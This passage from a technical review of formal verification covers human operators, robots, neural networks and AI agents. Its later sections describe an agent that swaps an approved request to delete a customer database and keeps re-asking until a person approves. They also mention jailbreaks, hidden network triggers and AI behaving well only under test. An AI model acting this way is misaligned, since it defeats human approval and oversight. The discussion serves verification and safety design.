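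Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the data than on the instructions.

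A predictor can also score very well on average yet almost entirely miss the errors that cause accidents. Suppose operators make a certain slip once in 10,000 choices, and a predictor makes it a hundred times too rare. Its average score gets worse by less than 0.0005, a tiny fraction of Centaur's lead over the older models. Centaur's test also supplied the person's real choices up to each prediction, whereas a model of an operator has to generate long sequences of its own, in which one wrong choice affects the next. A network of this size is also far too large to search exhaustively. An engineer could sample from it or learn a small finite model from its answers, as Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle did with their simulated driver, but some behaviour might be lost.

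### People who adapt, and models that allow everything

Even an accurate model describes how people behaved when they were measured, and their behavior changes as they learn how a new machine works. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that people miss more automation failures when the automation is more reliable. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its operator catches 90% of the failures, so one use in 10,000 ends in an uncaught failure. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. A model that assumes the operator hasn't changed predicts that uncaught failures will fall to a tenth of their previous rate. But if the operator has relaxed and now catches only half of the failures, the rate falls only by half.

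People adapted in the handover study too. Volunteers practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and seven of the ten failed at least once first. The 88% therefore applies to people who have already adjusted to the robot. The researchers found no significant trend over the next ten handovers, but ten handovers are little evidence of how someone will behave after a year on the job. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), which reviews models of people as opponents, collaborators or uncertain agents, presents human adaptation as an opportunity for future work.

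Engineers can avoid predicting what people will do by letting the modelled person take any action at any time. A proof of safety then holds however people adapt, as long as the model includes every action they take. In practice, a model includes only the actions somebody thought to include. Most models leave out, for example, a worker taping over a sensor to save time.

The drawback of this approach is false alarms. With no limit on errors, a pilot could go through the eight-step checklist from the discussion of operator errors in 100 million ways, only one of which follows the procedure. In the handover task, an unrestricted person can look away until the robot gives up, which immediately violates the requirement that every handover eventually succeeds. The person can also take hold of the leg and then let go during the two seconds the gripper takes to open. A model checker would report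 a dropped leg, although this never happened in the 98 handovers in which the robot kept its grip.

Whether that is a false alarm depends on how many handovers there will be. No drops in 98 attempts is compatible with a true drop rate of up to about 3%, or up to about 30 dropped legs a day in a factory with 1,000 daily handovers. An engineer who dismisses the alarm by adding a rule that people hold on for at least two seconds can test that rule with far less data than a complete model of how people behave would need.

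## Bounds on performance from models with stated limits

The handover experiment puts the true rate of dropped legs somewhere between zero and about 3%. This range is too wide for a prediction, but a model that includes it can still give the lowest and highest failure rates that fit the data. Probabilistic model checking computes such bounds on how likely an event is, whereas ordinary model checking determines only whether it can happen. Engineers mostly do this with general-purpose tools such as PRISM and Storm.

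### Chance and choice

In a Markov chain, each possible next state has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. If an operator's fatigue matters, the state therefore has to include it.

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, modelled a drone operator this way. The drone flies itself between six waypoints while the operator steers its camera. At each attempt the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability, and the image is good with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high. After a bad image the drone circles for 10 time units and the operator tries again. On average 85% of attempts succeed, so the expected delay x at a waypoint satisfies

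x = 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (10 + x)

which gives about 1.8 time units. The model also counts the operator's completed tasks. After ten of them, accuracy falls by 30%, and the same calculation gives a delay of 6.8. A probabilistic model checker solves a system of such equations, one for each state.

A Markov decision process adds choices. In some states several actions are possible, each with its own probabilities for what happens next. Suppose a fault occurs while an operator is busy. The automation can sound the alarm immediately, in which case the operator misses it with probability 0.2. It can also wait until the operator is free. The operator then misses the alarm with probability only 0.05, but there is a 0.1 chance that the fault causes harm during the wait. The two actions lead to harm with these probabilities:

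alarm now: 0.2

wait: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The tool works backwards from the outcomes. It gives the value 1 to every state in which harm has occurred and 0 to every state from which harm is impossible, and computes the others from their successors:

value(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × value(s′)

If the model has loops, the tool repeats this until the values settle. The result is the worst-case probability, and replacing max with min gives the best case. An engineer designing the automation wants the minimum and the strategy that achieves it. If someone the engineer doesn't control makes the choice, the maximum is the safe figure.

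In the drone study, the choices are the drone's routes. Each stretch of road takes 60 time units, and the combined model of drone and operator has about 60,000 states. Some routes cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to notice the drone. For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan computed with PRISM takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether takes at least 1,040 time units.

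The operator also chooses the road at certain checkpoints, and these choices affected the results more than accuracy or fatigue did, because even a tired operator delays the drone by only 6.8 time units per waypoint, while one extra stretch of road adds 60. All these results depend on what Feng and colleagues call "fictional numbers". They had no data from real operators, and chose values that follow general trends in human factors research.

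A fixed probability for each road is a strong assumption, because an operator may redirect the drone for unforeseen reasons. Feng and colleagues therefore also built a game in which the operator may choose any road and the drone needs a plan that works against every choice. If the operator never leaves a checkpoint decision to the drone, the expected mission time rises to about 3,500 units, nearly nine times the figure for the fixed probabilities. Operators are not expected to be this unhelpful, but this is the expected time that can be guaranteed when nothing is known about their choices of road.

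Some worst cases are too unrealistic to be useful. In a later version of the game, the operator can keep the drone circling one waypoint forever in the hope of a better picture. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) excludes this with a fairness assumption, under which someone who repeatedly faces the same choice eventually takes every option. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, restrict agents to short lists of "if this holds, do that" rules, because people can't carry out very complex plans. With their logic, an engineer could check whether the operator has a simple procedure that keeps the chance of failure below a limit. If the rules involve no randomness, this check is only slightly harder than an NP-complete problem.

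The code for a model can contain mistakes. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* page gives the code for both versions of the drone model. In the game version, both branches of the line for a tired operator under high workload lead to a good image, so this operator never fails. In the other version, the second branch leads to a bad image, so the difference is presumably a typing error. It makes the operator perform better than intended, and the model checker cannot detect the error. The published results may come from a different copy of the code.

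### Ranges in place of unknown probabilities

Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise between fixed probabilities and an unrestricted operator. If an operator chooses among three roads at a checkpoint, the possible probabilities of the choices form a triangle, and each corner represents an operator who always takes the same road. A fixed set of probabilities is one point in the triangle. An engineer with some data can choose a smaller region of the triangle and compute the worst case within it. The corner of that region where the worst case occurs also shows which of the operator's habits is most worth measuring.

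An interval model defines such a region by giving each transition a lower and an upper bound. In the example below, an operator hears an alarm, and each response has a different chance of harm.

| Response | Probability range | Chance of harm | Value in worst case | Value in best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Late | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

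To find the worst case, the tool first assigns each response its lower bound, which accounts for 0.92 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.08 to the most harmful responses first, without exceeding any upper bound. The resulting probability of harm is 0.06. Assigning the remainder to the least harmful responses first gives the best case, 0.012. A model checker can repeat this step at every state as it works backwards, and the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes an efficient algorithm for it.

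That survey's definition requires every lower bound to be above zero, so that the same transitions are possible throughout the range. This makes it awkward to model human errors that nobody has observed yet, because the natural range for their probability starts at zero. The definition in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) allows a lower bound of zero.

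Now suppose that an automation fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 missions, and that the operator misses it with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. If a miss always leads to harm, an interval model gives

0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 missions

0.001 × 0.05 = 5 in 100,000 missions

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if 0.01 to 0.05 is the miss rate during actual faults. Suppose instead that the company measured it by sending test alarms on ordinary missions. Out of 100,000 missions, 100 have a fault, and in 1,000 to 5,000 the operator is unable to catch one. If faults and lapses are independent, they coincide in 1 to 5 missions. But they may have a common cause, such as an electrical failure that disrupts the automation and dims the display, or a storm that causes faults and keeps the operator busy. The two rates allow all 100 faults to occur in missions when the operator would miss them. Without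 independence, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times the upper bound with independence.

The interval model does not show this problem. The arrow from "fault" to "missed" in its diagram is labeled with the range 0.01 to 0.05, on the assumption that the measured range applies during faults. Better data can justify this assumption, but collecting them takes many missions. Operators would have to catch 59 real faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss at most 5%, and 59 faults take about 59,000 missions to occur. A simulator can produce that many faults much sooner, but the results apply to real missions only if operators behave the same way in both.

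Interval models can also be too pessimistic, because they allow each state its own worst-case value. Suppose an operator responds to any alarm with the same unknown probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8, and harm follows if the operator responds to the first of two alarms but not the second. The probability of harm is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. An interval model can use 0.8 for the first alarm and 0.2 for the second, which gives a valid but loose upper bound of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The textbook-style introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a separate work from the survey of the same name, suggests checking a drawing of the model for any parameter that appears on the arrows out of two different states.

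This limitation is hard to avoid. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that working backwards state by state gives the right answer in general only if the uncertain values in different states are independent. Human parameters usually aren't independent across states, since one person's attentiveness affects every alarm in a mission. An engineer can split the parameter's range into narrow slices, check each one and take the worst result. In the example, ten slices lower the bound from 0.64 to about 0.28.

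The ranges can come from data or from expert judgement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a study of insulin pumps that extracted patterns of patient behaviour from clinical data, and a study of a pharmacy that converted experts' estimates into error rates. The robot planner in *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) learned its first probabilities for human actions from only ten simulated trials of each of 11 cooking and cleaning tasks, and refined them in later trials. If an action succeeds in all ten trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

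### How errors build up over a mission

Engineers may have no range for each parameter, only a general idea of how far off the model could be. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is within e of the true one. It is then possible to imagine the model and the real system running side by side, with their random outcomes linked so that they take the same step with probability at least 1 − e. They are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. As long as they stay together, any event within those T steps either happens in both or happens in neither. Therefore

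|true probability − model's probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ T × e

With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the error can be as large as 0.18. If the model gives a 95% chance of success, the true chance could be anything from 77% to 100%.

| Steps, with e = 0.001 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

No better bound follows from e and T alone. If the model never fails and the real system fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the two differ by exactly this amount.

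Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same bound for models with different sets of states, so it also applies to abstractions. The bound requires each state of one model to have a counterpart in the other that satisfies the same basic facts and matches its next step to within e. For finite models, a program can find these counterparts, but its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of states.

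Bian and Abate warn about a simpler version of this condition, which compares only the probabilities of moving into whole groups of linked states. For example, a model might have 101 grades of operator alertness, from never missing an alarm to always missing it, with each grade one percentage point worse than the one before. Neighbouring grades are nearly the same, so the simpler definition links them, and the chain of links puts all 101 in one group. A model that leads to the best operator and one that leads to the worst both move into this group with probability 1, so they count as equivalent, even though two steps later only the second has missed the alarm.

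Requiring an exact match would not solve the problem, because an exact method would hardly ever merge two states that represent people. Any probability estimated from data will differ slightly from any other, and Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that even an infinitesimal change in one probability can stop two states from being equivalent. They also proved that deciding whether small adjustments to the probabilities can make two models match exactly is NP-complete.

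The bound is useful for short interactions and moderate probabilities. For a ten-step handover with e = 0.001, the error is at most one percentage point, which is small enough to tell a success rate of 88% from a target of 95%. The bound also shows that a model needs an e of about 0.00005 to keep the error within 0.01 over 200 steps.

The bound is almost useless for rare accidents. If the model gives a harm rate of 5 in 100,000 and the possible error is 0.18, the true rate could be 18%. Keeping the error below 5 in 100,000 over 200 steps would require an e of 0.00000025, and nobody can measure human behavior that precisely.

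Often only a few steps are uncertain. If the machine's part of the model is exact and the operator acts at most five times in the 200 steps, T is 5 and the largest error falls from 0.18 to 0.005. An interval model usually gives an even tighter bound, because it accounts for where in the mission each error would occur and whether it could lead to harm.

### Sampling runs instead of searching states

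Computing exact probabilities requires the whole model, so state explosion remains a problem. Feng and colleagues put PRISM's limit at around 10¹⁰ states, and the altitude autopilot with two pilots has 4.2 × 10¹³. Statistical model checking avoids the search. The program simulates the model many times, checks the property on each run, and uses the fraction of successful runs as its estimate. To come within ε of the model's true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it needs

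ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 18,445.

The number of runs given by the formula doesn't depend on the number of states. If each run of the two-pilot autopilot has 400 steps, the 18,445 runs take about 7.4 million steps. A program that handles a million steps per second would finish them in less than eight seconds, but would need 16 months to go through every state. However, the engineer has to give a probability for everything the pilots might do, which an exhaustive search does not require.

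Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, so an estimate to within one in a million would need 1.8 trillion runs. Showing that a failure is rare takes far fewer. If the true rate were one in a million, about 3 million runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so 3 million runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If even one of them fails, the engineer needs more runs.

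In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) used sampling to check whether an assembly robot's control software would start a recovery routine in time if the robot dropped a block. Their tool, developed at the engineering company Bosch and the French research institute CEA, translated the robot's 14 state machines into a form that a statistical model checker accepts. The property held with an estimated probability of 0.499, because the block falls half of the time in the model and the software checked for a fallen block only before starting to move it. After the team changed the software to keep checking, the estimate rose to 1. The whole check took less than a second.

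An estimate of 1 means that no sampled run failed. With 18,445 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,000, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases. They also compared their tool with an exhaustive one, using the example of a robot moving around a square grid. The exhaustive tool was faster for grids up to 110 cells wide. Beyond that, its running time kept growing exponentially, while the time for sampling grew linearly.

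Sampling also needs a rule for every choice. If an operator can take either of two roads and the model gives no probabilities, the program must use some rule to pick one, and the result applies only to that rule. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for Markov chains and for events within a limited time. Finding the worst case over all choices requires the backward calculation or a search over strategies.

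Engineers accept these limits when the alternative is billions of miles of test driving. Chouhan and Banda (2020), in *Formal Verification of Heuristic Autonomous Intersection Management Using Statistical Model Checking*, simulated a crossroads where a central program schedules self-driving cars, and found no collisions. They also put deliberate errors into the model to check that it would show a collision if one occurred. But simulated runs are evidence only about the model. If the model's steps are wrong by up to e, the error calculated earlier adds to the sampling error, and more runs will reduce only the sampling error.

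### Contracts between the parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning also keeps models small. Each part of the system has a contract, with an assumption about the part's environment and a guarantee about the part itself. A part fulfils its contract if the guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies the assumption. In the air-taxi proof by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the pilot's contract guaranteed a response to every warning one step later. A contract can also contain probabilities, which is a better way to model people.

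The contract for the automation in the fault example could be:

- Assumption: whenever a fault occurs, and whatever has happened before it, the operator misses it with probability at most 0.05.
- Guarantee: harm occurs in at most 5 of 100,000 missions.

The automation's designers must show that faults occur in at most 1 of 1,000 missions and that a fault the operator catches does no harm. Someone else must show that operators meet the assumption. The words "whenever a fault occurs, and whatever has happened before it" replace the assumption of independence. A miss rate from ordinary missions would not satisfy that wording, so the contract states a condition that the arrow in the interval model left out. If the company later hires different operators or changes their training, it must recheck only the assumption. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026)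 covers this kind of part-by-part reasoning for models whose probabilities are uncertain.

The guarantee doesn't hold when the assumption is false, but the added harm is limited if such missions are rare. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 missions the operator is ill and can't respond at all. Even if every one of these missions ended in harm, they would raise the bound only from 5 to 15 cases per 100,000. This calculation requires an estimate of how often the assumption fails, which usually has to come from monitoring the system in operation.

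Contracts can also be circular. Operators may respond reliably as long as false alarms are rare, and the automation may keep false alarms rare as long as operators set it up correctly. Both guarantees could then fail together. The circular reasoning is sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each one, at any later step, depends only on the other side's earlier behavior.

### Robots on farms

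In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a Markov chain to compare designs for a robot that treats strawberry plants against mildew at night with an ultraviolet lamp, which can injure people's eyes. An earlier hazard study found that the danger is greatest when someone approaches from the side while the robot is changing rows. The model has separate state machines for the person, the robot and the detection system. The robot pauses if it detects a person more than 3 metres away, and the researchers count it as an injury if a person comes within 3 metres while the robot is changing rows.

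They assumed three types of people:

| Person | Approaches the robot | Comes within 7 m | Comes within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaware of the risk but cautious | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware of the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

They also compared three detectors. The best one detects a person with probability 0.99 at any distance. An ordinary one has a probability of 0.4 beyond 7 metres and 0.7 between 3 and 7 metres, and the third doesn't work at all. PRISM gave injury probabilities above 0.1 when there was no working detector. The ordinary detector reduced the risk by a factor of about 10, and the best one by about 100. People's awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

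The absolute figures cannot be read as injury rates for a farm, because the approach probabilities are assumptions and the modelled person is always close enough to walk up to the robot. The comparison between detectors is more reliable, because halving the chance that people approach would roughly halve the risk with every detector. This holds only if people behave the same way around all of them, and workers might be less careful around a robot that has always stopped for them. The model also treats each detection attempt as independent, whereas mist on a camera that hides a person at eight metres may still hide them at four.

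Repeated attempts raise the same problem in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025). Two workers and two robots share the work in a Portuguese vineyard, and the plan must succeed with probability at least 0.95. Because exact checking becomes too slow for large teams, an ordinary planner first finds a plan without accounting for probabilities. The system then adds the probabilities, searches for better versions of the plan and verifies them.

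A robot identifies a vine variety successfully with probability 0.97 and may retry up to ten times. If the attempts were independent, all eleven would fail in about two of every 10¹⁷ tasks, and the target of 0.95 would be easy to meet. But Vázquez and colleagues list communication errors among the causes of failure, and at a spot with no signal every retry will fail. If all failures persisted through every retry in this way, two identification tasks at different spots would both succeed with probability 0.97², or about 0.94, which is below the target.

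## Neural networks and AI agents as the machine, and AI as the writer of proofs

In the models described so far, the machine either follows rules that engineers wrote or is represented only by a success rate. Many newer machines contain a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical parameters set by training on data. An engineer can write out the network's arithmetic for a verification tool, but checking it can be intractable even for a single step of the system.

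### Why a network is hard to check

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is therefore either on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, which compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each, so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

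Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this checking problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a guess at all the cases is easy to check. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because a network can encode satisfiability. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks of this kind. Each input stands for a logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", one unit can compute

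ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, so two more units per variable compute

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all of these results zero if and only if the formula has a solution.

This difficulty comes on top of state explosion. If an ACAS Xu network acts at every step, a check that covers 20 steps has to analyze 20 copies of it, or 6,000 units.

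Verifiers try to avoid most of the combinations by computing a range for each unit. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 0.6:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. If the tool treats them as independent, it concludes that y could be as large as 1, which is a false alarm. The tool then considers two cases for the second unit. If the unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and y equals x. If it is on, y is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The property therefore holds. The first unit needs no split because its input is never negative. This is the same kind of refinement as splitting "below" into "near" and "far" for the altitude autopilot. It becomes hard when many units could be on or off and the answer depends on most of them.

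### What verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks varied widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
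| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turn advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to the pixels don't change the image's class |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to a simpler approximation |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixels | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the image's class |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. When researchers first ran the ACAS Xu checks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, the competition limited each check to 116 seconds.

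The people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty, so a score of 94% does not mean that tools can answer 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. One proposer ran the winning tool on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each question, the tool left 5% undecided overall and 14% undecided for one network.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. The networks in the transformer problems had to be cut to two or three layers. Language models are transformers too, with many more layers and billions of parameters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model is far too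 large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds adds that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

Rounding also caused problems in the competition. A tool may find a counterexample that disappears when the organisers run the network, because the two programs round differently. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output missed by at most 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not refute another tool's proof. A proof with a very small margin may also fail for the network as it actually runs.

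### A correct network in an unsafe system

Suppose a network that reads the distance to the target replaces the capture rule in the altitude autopilot. A verifier proves that the network always chooses capture mode when the aircraft is one to three steps below the target. In the version that lets the pilot cancel capture, the aircraft can still climb through the target. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only the network's output for each input, and the overshoot takes several steps, including one by the pilot.

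Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, warn that analysing a learned component alone can miss risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system. They define its error rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in use, and people influence those weights. Suppose a landing aid misreads 1% of images in fog and 0.01% in clear weather, and 10% of landings take place in fog. The overall error rate is

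0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

If pilots come to trust the aid and make half of their landings in fog, the rate rises to about 0.5%, although the network hasn't changed.

For a network that works from camera images, the engineer must also specify which images can occur. The taxiing controller in the competition steers an aircraft using a camera. A second network, placed in front of it, generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, so only four inputs vary. A proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate. If that network never generates an image of a worker standing on the taxiway, the proof does not show what the controller would do if one were there.

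A theorem about a network can still serve as the network's guarantee in a contract, like the contract Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote for the conventional software copilot in their air taxi.

### AI agents with the language model left out

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as editing files, searching a database or sending an email. The language model is too large to verify, but the program that carries out its choices is ordinary software, which controls which actions are permitted and when a person must approve them. An engineer can model this program and assume that the language model may request any action at any time, like Bolton and Bass's unrestricted pump operator. A proof then holds whatever the language model does, even if someone replaces it or a malicious web page misleads it, provided that every action goes through the modelled program.

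Such a model can be tiny. Suppose an agent can request 15 different actions, and the program stores the current request (one of the 15, or none) and whether a person has approved. This gives 32 states. The property is that no risky action runs unless a person has approved that action. A search finds this counterexample:

1. The agent asks to delete a temporary file.
2. The person approves.
3. The agent changes its request to deleting the customer database.
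4. The program sees that a person has approved, and deletes the database.

To fix this, the program can store which action the person approved. The model then has 16 × 16 = 256 states, and the property holds.

*AgentVerify* (2026) applies this approach to an agent with 15 tools that runs on GPT-4-turbo, which was already an old model by then. The system maps each event to one of about 120 states and has 23 templates for properties in temporal logic. One template requires approval before a high-risk tool call, and another forbids the agent from deleting something and then sending an email.

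The researchers tested the system on 15 invented scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. In the harder ones, harmless steps separated the parts of a violation. For example, the agent read a file, transformed some data, and then emailed the file's contents.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| AgentVerify's analysis of complete runs | 86.67% |
| Contracts for the agent as a whole | 80.00% |
| Monitoring without temporal logic | 46.67% |
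| Checking the language model's outputs directly | 13.33% |

The gap between the first two methods is one scenario in 15. The tests also covered only recorded runs, so they measure how well the system detects violations that have occurred and cannot rule out violations in other runs. Checking a recorded run against a formula gives an exact answer, so the wrong verdicts probably came from how the system translated events into states, or from formulas that did not describe the violation.

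Some of the templates are questionable as specifications. One requires a person to confirm every critical action within the next k steps, so an agent that deletes a database and gets confirmation two steps later satisfies it. Another forbids deceptive answers, but the model checker can't decide which answers are deceptive, so someone or something else must do that first.

Even a correct approval rule guarantees only that a person approved each risky action. Suppose the person wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, independently each time. An unrestricted language model can keep asking, so the worst-case probability that a harmful action eventually runs is 1. After 14 harmful requests, the probability that at least one has been approved is above one half. If the program stops the agent after the first refusal, the worst case falls to 5%, but the program also stops agents whose harmless requests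 were refused. The 5% is itself an assumption, and someone who approves requests all day may well become less careful.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain mathematical guarantees for AI systems that are far more capable than these agents and act in the physical world. The design has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it does. These components correspond to the model, the property and the model checker, except that the world model has to include every future effect that matters for safety.

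The strongest reason for attempting this is that testing can miss dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to find, and an AI might behave well only when it recognises a test. A proof that covers every input has none of these gaps. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

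Critics object that such a proof is only about the world model. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes one critic, Andrew Dickson, on the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified the landing computer's software, but nobody had proved anything about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the program fail. Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting conditions, and does not expect machines that make DNA to come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and that this effort would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong.

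Dickson reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on formal verification at the British research agency ARIA, replied that the specification can allow for a probability of harm. Ammann argues that the world model can be correct without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature may be enough to prove a machine safe, and it needs no precise starting conditions.

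Ammann applies this to biology. Predicting the course of an infection would require simulating a human body, but showing that a virus cannot infect anyone might be much easier. An analyst could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since over-approximations usually exclude some acceptable cases. A crude model can thus support a strong claim, but here the claim covers only infection, and a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could cause harm in other ways.

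A better answer to Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods is to pair an advanced controller with a simple one that is known to be safe. Before each step, the system checks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards, and hands it control if it couldn't. The advanced controller then needs checking only a couple of steps ahead.

Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual humans do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. For example, if a million households each use either one kilowatt or nothing, independently and with equal probability, total demand will almost always be within 0.3% of 500,000 kilowatts. Such averaging can't predict what the one operator on duty will do when the grid fails. It also can't be relied on for the households if a heatwave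 makes them all switch on their air conditioning.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. One answer is the unrestricted operator, who may take any action at any time. This model can be enough for an interlock that cuts the power when a door opens. It fails when safety depends on someone responding to an alarm, because the engineer then needs evidence about how people respond. The critics are right that a proof cannot supply this evidence, but their objection is much weaker for systems that do not rely on a person's response.

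ARIA has been testing part of this agenda in a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann now directs. The original plan was to show that AI could control power grids and other physical systems with quantitative guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

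ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-round projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects, which share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their subjects include both programs that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

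ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Neither cites the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason, but the programme has moved towards software, where a model can match the real thing most closely. Formal verification already has a good record there. In an earlier American programme, verified software components on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The British programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell how far its methods will extend beyond software.

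### When AI writes the proofs

Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that theorem proving needed highly trained experts to guide it. AI has since made that objection outdated. According to Ammann's 2025 reply, AI systems' success rate on a benchmark of formal mathematics problems rose from 26% to 63% in a year. By November 2026, Anthropic could release a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP.

An engineer can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. The AI writes the proof in a formal language and tries again if the kernel rejects a step. Dalrymple notes that this check is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof must cover all cases.

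A proof can also avoid state explosion. For the original altitude autopilot, it is enough to prove this statement:

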